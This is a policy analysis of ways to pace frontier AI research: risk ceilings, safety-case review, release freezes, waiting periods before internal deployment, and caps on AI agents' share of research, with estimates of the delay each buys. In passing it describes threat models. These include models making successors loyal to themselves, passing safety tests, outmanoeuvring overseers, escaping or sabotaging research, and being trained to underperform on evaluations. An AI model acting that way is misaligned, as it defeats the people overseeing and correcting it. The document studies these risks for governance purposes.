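A fixed monthly ceiling also limits the rate of risk but not the total. If takeoff lasted three years and all three companies each stayed just under 1% a month, the total would reach 66%. Six companies at 1% would reach about 64% in 17 months. Slowing down only helps if the monthly risk falls by more than enough to make up for the extra months. To hold the total at 40% over three years, a regulator would need a ceiling of about 0.5%. The calculation also assumes the risk is spread evenly, while the project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, in which case the ceiling for the worst months would have to be above 1%.

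The delay to research is hard to predict because it depends on what the assessors conclude, and it could range from nothing to a complete halt. A company whose assessed risk is below the ceiling can go as fast as it likes. A company above the ceiling has to lower its risk, and could keep a new model out of research, switch to a safer but less efficient way of training, or use more compute for monitoring, all of which slow research.

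### The case for safety-case review

The AI Futures Project argued in August that a risk ceiling's main attraction is its flexibility. Speed is only a proxy for danger, and a limit on compute slows safe and dangerous research alike. Under a risk ceiling, a company can go ahead with any research for which it has a strong safety case.

Review can also delay research when the delay is most useful. The project estimates that holding a company to a constant share of compute for research gains most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. The project would prefer to have that time late in takeoff, when a mistake is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

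The incentives also differ. A compute cap gives a company an incentive to get as much capability as possible out of each chip. Under a risk ceiling, several companies might all adopt algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower the assessed risk of each. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to humans, a general slowdown would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw that model and find a fix before continuing. A failed safety case would force it to do so.

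### The case against relying on it now

By November the project had published a much less favourable post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover argues that nobody knows how to do the assessment, without disputing that a perfect assessor would be valuable. If a model is capable enough to be dangerous, there is currently no compelling way to show that it is safe, even in theory. Assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on much as before with official approval.

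This seems right about the state of the science. The Frontier Risk Report drew on unusual access to several companies but contains no estimate of the probability to which a ceiling would apply. It is also unclear what the assessors would be estimating. The August proposal acknowledges that takeover might happen in many steps and people could disagree about which one makes it irreversible. A definition that counts only a late step, such as a billion deaths, is easy to apply but of little use, since governments might have lost the power to intervene well before then. An earlier step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to shut down the company's data centre, makes more sense but is still vague.

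One reply is that a weak science need not favour the companies. If a company has to prove that its model is safe, and nobody can prove this, a strict assessor would refuse every time, and the rule would in practice be a halt. Westover also worries about this outcome, since too long a pause could let an adversary get ahead and would postpone AI's benefits. The result depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator bears it, as in Anthropic's October draft, the same weak science leads towards approval.

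Companies could pressure a strict assessor to be more lenient. A handful of companies would be spending huge sums on each model, and an assessor who withheld approval would face all their lawyers. Anthropic's draft would even have let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's account does not mention anything that would stop companies from choosing friendlier evaluators next time. Having the government appoint several assessors would reduce this problem, though assessors hoping for more government work might be tempted to please officials.

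Officials could also misuse outside review to punish a company. This is harder to do with a compute cap, because the same cap can apply to every company and anyone can check whether a company used more than its permitted share. Assessing a safety case takes judgement, so a government could pressure the assessors and nobody could easily prove bias. The project acknowledged this in August, before Westover raised favouritism as an objection. The usual protections are written reasons, published standards and a right of appeal. Amodei's administrative process and the due process promised in the SAFE outline are moves towards such protections. But it is hard to write detailed standards for an argument that nobody yet knows how to make, and appeals take time.

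Westover's other large objection is that a review blocking only dangerous deployments doesn't address the risk that someone steals the algorithms or the model before deployment. Such a review might also stop the company too late. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A fast feedback loop makes this worse, because a lot could change within the single month an assessor had to forecast.

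The broader versions of review partly address this. The August proposal would assess everything a company does over the coming month, and Amodei's assessments would begin before training and include security. Either could in principle stop a company whose research was easy to steal. But the August proposal acknowledges that short-term assessments have trouble accounting for harms that spread beyond the company, such as theft by competitors, and give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

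If a bad result can stop a company's work, the company also has a reason not to look for one. Westover expects companies to release fewer models to the public and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, including tests of hacking ability like the ones that led to the July incident. People outside the companies would then know less about what the newest models can do.

Westover would start with blunt limits, such as a six-month bar on using new models for research or a cap on research compute, and develop the science of risk assessment in the meantime. The August proposal had a similar order, with safety-case review as the most ambitious option and the one that needed the most preparation. Leicht also treats "safety gates" as one of several tools to use in sequence. Amodei disagrees, and would rather block models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards than cap research compute.

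A blunt limit and a review can work together, because the limit does not require anyone to agree about the risk, and the review can catch a particular model that is dangerous at any speed. Lifland would, in effect, give the government the power to block but not count on it to set the pace. Assessors could start making monthly estimates now, with no penalty attached, so that there would be some record of how often they had been wrong by the time a ceiling applied. That record would help least with takeover, which nobody can observe in advance, but it could show whether assessors had foreseen smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments.

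## Do freezes on deployment slow research inside the company?

A deployment freeze keeps a finished model out of use, either for a set time or until the company meets some condition. A government could impose one, like other blunt limits, before anyone knows how to assess a safety case. Its effect on research depends on whose use it stops. A freeze on public release keeps a new model from customers but still lets the company use it in its own research, where the feedback loop runs. A freeze on internal deployment stops that use.

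### Freezes on public release

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the release pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The US government has also held models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, lists export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restrictions on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

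A release freeze, like a review before release, still lets the company use the model itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could. This is roughly what happened with Claude Mythos. Anthropic deployed a first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released the model to the public four months later.

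*If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) uses a METR chart to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Between late February and late September, the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. If those points are comparable to points on Epoch's index, where frontier models gain about 15 a year, Anthropic's researchers were using models about four months ahead of the public's. A release freeze widens this gap for as long as research continues.

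The case against widening it starts from how an AI takeover might happen. A company uses an AI to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it has the ability and the desire to. Safeguards at release may come too late, because the successor's goals depend heavily on the AI that built it. By the time the company is deciding on release, a misaligned successor may be able to pass safety tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Rivals may also be close behind, which would make it hard to keep such a useful model off the market.

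*Beware delaying public deployment* therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. The post presents this as a tentative view that could easily change. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar point about timing, and adds that even storing a powerful model's weights is a risk if somebody can steal them. A release freeze doesn't remove that risk, because the company still has the weights on its servers.

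A release freeze does have benefits. It keeps the model from people who would use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and the post accepts that this probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also slows research at other companies, which could use a public model to automate their own research or train their models on its outputs. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release. But the slowdown falls mostly on companies that are already behind, while the leader, which sets the pace of the frontier, keeps its best model and gets a longer lead.

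A release freeze might also make a later freeze on internal deployment easier to introduce, by getting companies and officials used to the idea of holding a model back. According to the post, this is very possible, and people who support release freezes for this reason should say so.

Some laws delay release even though that isn't their purpose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model to the public. Making companies liable for harm could also delay release, because a model mostly harms outsiders after it is released. A cautious company would hold the model back but keep using it internally. Companies may also hold models back by choice. Stix and colleagues expect them to reduce outside access to gain an advantage over competitors, and a release freeze would do such a company very little harm.

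### Could a release freeze speed research up?

Holding back a product could free computing power for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a frontier company's compute in which 19% serves customers, 64% goes to capability research, and the rest goes to misuse filters and other research or sits idle.

Suppose the company stopped serving customers altogether and moved all of that compute to capability research. Research compute would rise from 64% of the total to 83%, an increase of about 30%. At a research elasticity of 0.5, the new speed relative to the old would be:

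(83 / 64)^0.5 ≈ 1.14

Research would therefore go about 14% faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.45, which gives about 12%. The elasticity would be higher if the extra compute also ran more AI researchers, but even at 1 the gain would be 30%.

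Any realistic release freeze would free less compute than this. The company would keep selling its existing models, so most of the 19% would still go to serving them. The freeze would mainly free the compute set aside to serve the new model. If that were a tenth of the compute for customers, research would speed up by about 1.5%.

Lost revenue slows research, but this effect takes longer. Customers who want the newest model may go to a competitor, leaving the company less money for chips. In the extreme example, the company's total compute would have to shrink by about 23% to cancel the gain to research. Investors do not seem to have expected losses on that scale from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although the company announced several other things at the same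 time.

A release freeze of a few months would probably not change the speed of the company's own research much, and might increase it slightly. A freeze that lasted for years could slow research by depriving the company of money, but a government that wanted to slow research could do so more directly.

### Waiting periods before internal use

A waiting period puts the delay inside the loop, between training a model and letting it do research. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives one of the more detailed designs. It works like this:

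1. The company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, the rule covers the whole model family. A minimum capability level keeps harmless models out.
2. The company files the checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, which starts the clock.
3. For a fixed number of calendar days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would start at 10 days and possibly work up to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, for example when many copies work together or when a model has a long-term memory.
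4. After the last day, the company may put the checkpoint to work internally.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can approve the early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident. The example is a harmful model that is already causing damage, when the company has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the approval.

This design is attractive because the wait ends after a fixed number of days. The company doesn't have to convince anyone that its model is safe, and an auditor doesn't have to judge a safety case. Testers would still have time to find something alarming, but stopping deployment at that point would require a separate power.

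Training continues during the wait. Wang considered also blocking work on the next checkpoint, but decided against it because companies would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate while training was paused. The design therefore delays the company's use of better automated researchers but doesn't restrict its training compute.

The waiting period in Amodei's principles would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. Amodei describes a spectrum from routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between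 the two.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety researchers can use it from the first day, and apparently so can staff doing any other work that is not capability research, whereas Wang would allow only safety testing.

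Exempting safety work has a benefit beyond the delay, because for two weeks safety researchers would have a better research assistant than capabilities researchers.

But two weeks is short for a serious evaluation. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of published testing periods, quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten business days, so under Anthropic's trial a new model could start on capability research halfway through an evaluation of the EU's recommended length. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to finish the evaluation and act on the results.

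### How much delay a waiting period buys

Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Model for both lengths. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Length of wait | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
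|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, so the true delay could be much larger or smaller. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for 14 days assumes the wait stays in place throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from one model and rest on the same guesses.

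The delays are modest because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 20% faster, then in a 60-day wait the company would make as much progress with the old model as it would have made in 50 days with the new one, so it would lose 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days. The loss approaches 60 days only when the old model is nearly useless by comparison.

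The company waits again for each new model, so the losses add up over a takeoff. Häggström calculates a simple upper bound for Anthropic's trial. If there are six more generations of models before humans lose control, and all progress stops for 14 days in each, the total is 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half of that, mainly because some progress would continue during each wait.

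Figures from earlier work on the loop allow a rough check that does not depend on the AI Futures Model. At 15 index points of progress a year, a 60-day wait would keep the company's AI researchers about 2.5 points behind its best model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 9% productivity gain per point, so research would run about 19% slower, and the company would lose about 70 days of research over a year. For a 14-day wait, the same calculation gives a loss of about 18 days. These results are in the same range as Lifland's, though the 9% is a rough estimate.

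By these estimates, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay SAR by about two months and add another one and a half to three months between SAR and TED-AI. The second delay comes late in takeoff, when extra time is probably most valuable.

Still, the total delay falls well short of what Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which he says that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by a little over twice as long. At that ratio, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and the ratio seems to fall as the wait gets longer. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal but wants a longer period. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors have to do the same.

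### Nine months or a fixed ceiling

The AI Futures Project's version, from August, would make a company wait nine months before using any new model for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) mentions a variant based on capability instead of age, in which a company could use a newer model for research as long as it was no more capable than the models the company had nine months earlier.

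The growth law shows why such a rule has more effect in a fast takeoff. Without a rule, and with AI doing all the research, the effective workforce E is proportional to current software efficiency A. With a waiting period of length L, it depends on the efficiency of the models the company had at time t − L:

E(t) = k × A(t − L)

If software efficiency doubles every D months, a wait of L months leaves the workforce 2^(−L/D) times as large as it would otherwise be. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. At that rate, nine months is two doublings, so a nine-month wait leaves the workforce at a quarter of the size, and a three-month wait leaves it at 63%. A nine-month wait would leave 77% if efficiency doubled every two years, but only about 0.2% if it doubled every month.

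That last case would not arise in practice, because the rule would have slowed progress long before efficiency was doubling every month. A waiting period works a bit like a brake that presses harder as the car speeds up. (The formula also overstates the effect somewhat, since engineers can make an old model cheaper to run and so get more copies of it from the same chips.)

This may help politically, because people who doubt that AI will ever rapidly improve itself should expect little harm from the rule and so have less reason to oppose it. The AI Futures Project also likes the rule because it would delay when the AI systems doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research or make the next model loyal to themselves.

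A fixed ceiling is stricter than a waiting period. The government would choose a capability level and ban any model above it from AI research, however old the model was. A waiting period only delays improvements in the AI researchers, while a ceiling would stop them from improving past the chosen level, although a company could still run more of them by buying chips or cutting the cost of each copy. The ceiling would remove much of the feedback that could make progress accelerate, leaving something closer to ordinary research.

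The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could adopt a permanent ceiling only if it were fairly high. Under a low one, foreign companies would eventually have better AI researchers than domestic companies could use. A high ceiling restricts nobody until models reach it, so it could be sensible to agree on one early.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also favours pacing by blocking internal deployment, which he prefers to moving compute away from capability research. According to Lifland and Dean, Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments decide what a company may do. This makes a block more precise than a waiting period, because a model that failed its assessment would stay out of research for as long as the problem lasted, while the company could keep using models that had passed. The disadvantage is that it requires a convincing assessment,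 which a fixed wait avoids.

### Public release before internal use

Some people would reverse the usual order and make companies release a model before using it for research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the model to be public during it, so no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton's simpler version would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development, though Brinton does not think this alone would be enough to pace AI.

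In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Yedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning that a company should take the smaller risk first. Public release is risky because users may get around the safeguards and do harm. Letting the model build its successor is riskier, so a company that does not trust a model enough to release it should not trust it with research either.

When Anthropic pauses the release of a model now, the model can still do research once the 14 days are up. Patel's rule would prevent this, so a safety problem that delayed release would also delay the automated research loop. Outsiders would also see each generation of models before it helped build the next one, and the gap that Brinton measured would become negative.

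The rule has drawbacks. If companies can get a better AI researcher only by releasing it, they will rush releases more, perhaps before their safeguards are ready. Rivals would get every new model sooner, which would speed up their research. Patel also worries that releasing ever more capable models could become very unpopular, and that companies might fear a strong government reaction if they continued.

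A rule would also have to define a public release, since a company could offer a model at an extremely high price or only to a few selected partners. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such limited access misses most of the benefits of a real release, so the rule would probably need to set minimum requirements for how many people can use the model and on what terms.

### What counts as a new model?

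In the estimates above, every improvement has to wait, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to stay below that threshold by improving its research model in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 3 index points and the company makes its model 2 points better every two months. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, no version has to wait, even though the model is 12 points better after a year.

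Wang's design closes this loophole by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The second update would be 4 points ahead of that model, so it would have to wait. The threshold must still be small, though. If models improve by 15 points a year, a 3-point threshold is about 73 days of progress. A company that filed every checkpoint would always have one that had completed a 60-day wait and was less than 3 points behind its newest model. It could therefore use the newest model immediately, and the rule would have no effect.

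Measuring capability is also hard when the company has a reason to want a low score. In Wang's design, the developer first states whether a model is covered and pays a penalty if that claim is wrong. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could give the model some extra training on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

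A rule based only on age avoids most of these problems. The auditor checks the fingerprint and the date. Any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so the rule would also catch a company that trained an old, approved model on the outputs of a new one. But a minor bug fix would have to wait as long as a major new model, which is one reason to have an emergency exception.

The effect of a freeze also depends on when the waiting period starts. If it started at the first checkpoint of a training run and covered all later ones, a 60-day wait could end before a three-month run did, and the company would lose nothing. If it starts only when training ends, someone has to decide when that is, and companies often keep training a model after they have begun to use it. Wang's preferred rule gives each checkpoint its own waiting period, so the company can use early checkpoints sooner but has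 to wait the full time for the finished model.

None of these definitions covers improvements made outside the model. A company could get more research out of a model whose waiting period ended long ago by writing better software to coordinate its AI researchers or buying more chips to run them on.

### What counts as AI research?

Auditors also have to decide which uses of a new model are forbidden during the wait. The AI Futures Project proposes that they look at what a model is doing and judge whether it is conducting or assisting AI research. The project thinks this is doable with some practice.

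Designing an experiment to improve training is clearly capability research, and answering questions about the company's holiday policy clearly isn't, but some of a model's work is harder to classify. It might fix a bug in code that both safety and capability teams use, or build a tool for customers that the company's own researchers then adopt. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot define the category precisely, and suggest that the exact line matters less as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from permitted work.

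Anthropic's 14-day trial defines the research it rules out by purpose, as work "aimed at" improving future models. A company can reasonably instruct its own staff this way, but an auditor would find the rule hard to enforce because much work has more than one purpose. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. A company under pressure could describe much of its work as safety research and be partly right.

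Wang's rule is easier to check because it permits only safety testing. If the logs show a new model writing code for the training team, the auditor does not need to ask why. But the rule also bars harmless uses and safety research that goes beyond testing. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

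Both kinds of rule depend on the auditor seeing all of the company's computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could obey a waiting period on the machines the auditor monitors and break it on others. Checking a rule about models requires a reliable account of the company's compute, even though the rule does not limit compute.

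The freeze has another gap if the company sells the new model during the wait. The company's own researchers could not use the model, but a competitor's could from the day of release, and so could a contractor paid to do research for the company. Lifland and Dean distinguish rules that cover only internal use from "uniform" ones that also cover outside users. A uniform rule would require the seller to recognise and block customers doing frontier AI research. Anthropic has begun trying to do this, but its filters would face the same difficult cases as the auditors, with much less information about the customer's work.

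## What would a limit on AI agents' share of research achieve?

A company that cannot use its newest model for research can still run more copies of an older one. A limit on AI agents' share of research would prevent that, because it would apply to every model. It would also tie the speed of research to the number of people doing it. If agents may do at most nine tenths of the work, humans have to do the rest, and a company cannot hire people nearly as fast as it can copy a model.

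How strict the limit is depends on what "share" means. It could mean the share of research tasks that agents carry out, the share of research output they produce, or the share of research compute used to run them. A 90% limit could be severe under one definition and have almost no effect under another.

### Tasks, output or compute

An auditor could measure agents' share of research by sampling tasks from a company's logs and counting how many an agent completed. Companies already publish rough figures of this kind, such as the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute.

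Counting tasks is a poor way to measure how much the work is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, a company's engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of its code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very little value.

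A task limit is also easy to game. The company decides what counts as one task, so it can split human work into many small tasks, combine an agent's work into a few large ones, or have a person do the last step of every task. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog also objects that having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run a hundred quick analyses that nobody would have paid a human to do, AI's share of tasks rises but research doesn't speed up. The company could later drop those analyses to comply with a limit without slowing its research.

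AI's share of output can be defined as the fraction that the same staff would not have produced without AI. If AI makes them four times as productive, its share is three quarters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "four times" precisely, to mean that the company would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour.

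This definition is the closest to what drives the feedback loop, but nobody can observe how the company would perform without AI. Staff estimates are unreliable. In an early 2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A company under a limit would also have a reason to encourage staff to give low estimates, or to credit a human with any result that began with a human's prompt.

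**Compute.** An auditor could measure how much of a company's research compute runs agents rather than experiments and training runs. This is probably the easiest share to check, if the auditor can see all of the company's chips. But the same chips do more work as software improves. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the starting rate Chan and colleagues assume, the same compute supplies more than six times as much AI labour after a year.

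Running agents is also hard to distinguish from running experiments. Reinforcement learning involves running a model on many tasks and training it on the results, so a company could set its agents useful research problems and call it training. It could also buy agents' work from another company, and that work would use none of its own compute.

### How fast could research go under a limit?

Suppose the limit applies to output and the human staff stays the same size. If humans supply labour H and AI may produce at most a share s of the total, total labour cannot exceed:

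H / (1 − s)

A 90% limit on AI agents' share of research labour would allow total labour of up to ten times the human labour. Tadepalli converts labour into speed with Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the speed.

| Limit on AI's share of output | Most labour, compared with humans alone | Fastest software progress, for the same compute | Time to make five years of progress at the old pace |
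|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 1.5 times | about 3.4 years |
| 90% | 10 times | about 3.5 times | about 17 months |
| 99% | 100 times | about 12.6 times | about 5 months |

Once the company reaches the limit, a better model cannot add more labour. Research effort then stops rising, so under the growth law progress gradually slows. Any limit below 100% would therefore eventually stop a runaway loop that works through labour, but research might already be dangerously fast by then. With a 99% limit, the maximum speed is higher than the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

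Small measurement errors also make a large difference when the limit is high. If an auditor reports a share of 90% when the true figure is 95%, total labour is 20 times human labour instead of 10, and software progress can be 5.2 times as fast instead of 3.5. I expect errors of this size to be common because output is so hard to measure.

The formula leaves out several things, and some of them would raise the ceiling:

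- **Hiring.** Under a 90% limit, each extra unit of human work permits nine units of AI work. Doubling the human staff would raise the maximum speed by about 46%. A company might hire people mainly for the AI labour they permit.
- **More compute.** Four times the research compute would raise every speed in the table by about 87%.
- **Crowding.** Labour in Greenblatt's formula means people working faster, which is worth more than having more people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold gain to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Ten agents working side by side duplicate some of each other's work, so the real ceiling is probably lower.
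- **Training compute.** Software is only one source of better models. Cotra estimates that software progress has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. On those figures, a 90% limit would allow overall progress at about 2.3 to 2.7 times the old pace.

Unlike a waiting period, a limit on output restricts capability research all the time, along with safety research unless the rule exempts it, and makes people do work that agents could do more cheaply.

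### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whether a limit would constrain AI research today depends on how much AI already contributes to it. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the METR staff saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

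METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a lot on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving fastest on those.

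METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

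Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, tentatively estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive today. If software progress is two to three times as fast and labour counts for about half of it, researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's figure is higher because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve times.

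If AI agents increase research output tenfold, they account for 90% of it. If Cotra is right, a 90% limit would only now be starting to constrain Anthropic, and would mainly prevent further acceleration. A 50% limit would undo most of the acceleration so far.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an alert threshold close to this point, when progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

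### How much of the speed-up came from compute?

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but disputes how much of it to credit to AI. The argument goes like this:

1. AI makes researchers K times as productive, so they have K times as many ideas ready to test.
2. Ideas are of little use without compute to test them, so a sensible company also increases its research compute K times.
3. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. AI labour accounts for 55% of the gain (in logarithms), and compute for 45%.

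According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which leaves open whether compute for experiments grew faster. Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher who reported being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

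The argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had a reason to do. It also assumes that the company could keep getting more research compute at the same cost, but the chips may have had to come from training or from customers. If each doubling of research compute made additional compute about 2.5 times as expensive, AI's share would return to 80%.

Spending data do not settle whether compute explains why progress sped up. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But steady fourfold growth cannot explain the speedup. Compute could explain it only if its growth accelerated or a larger share went to research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, disagrees with Tadepalli, writing that compute growth has not accelerated. A monthly record of Anthropic's research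 compute since 2024 would probably resolve this.

The two readings imply different policies. Suppose overall progress has doubled. If AI labour caused 80% of the acceleration, progress without it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace, so a strict limit on agents would undo most of the speed-up. On Tadepalli's reading, removing the AI labour but keeping the extra compute would still leave progress at about 1.5 times the old pace. Returning research compute to its old path but keeping the agents would leave progress at about 1.6 times the old pace. The two limits would be almost equally effective, and compute is much easier to count. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute.

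Tadepalli's reading also changes the level at which a limit on AI's share of output would start to have an effect. If compute grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive to explain the same software progress. AI's share of output would then be 50 to 67%, and a 90% limit would have no effect at Anthropic today. A regulator who set that limit now could not tell whether it was slowing research.

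### Can labour replace compute?

Greenblatt's formula treats the two inputs as partly interchangeable. If they are not, a limit on agents could have a very different effect. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how interchangeable they are, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute when its price falls.

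The result is a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research. If it is exactly 1, the relationship has the same form as Greenblatt's formula.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in two ways and got opposite answers from the same data. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run. Frontier models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive even as compute has become cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero,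 which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

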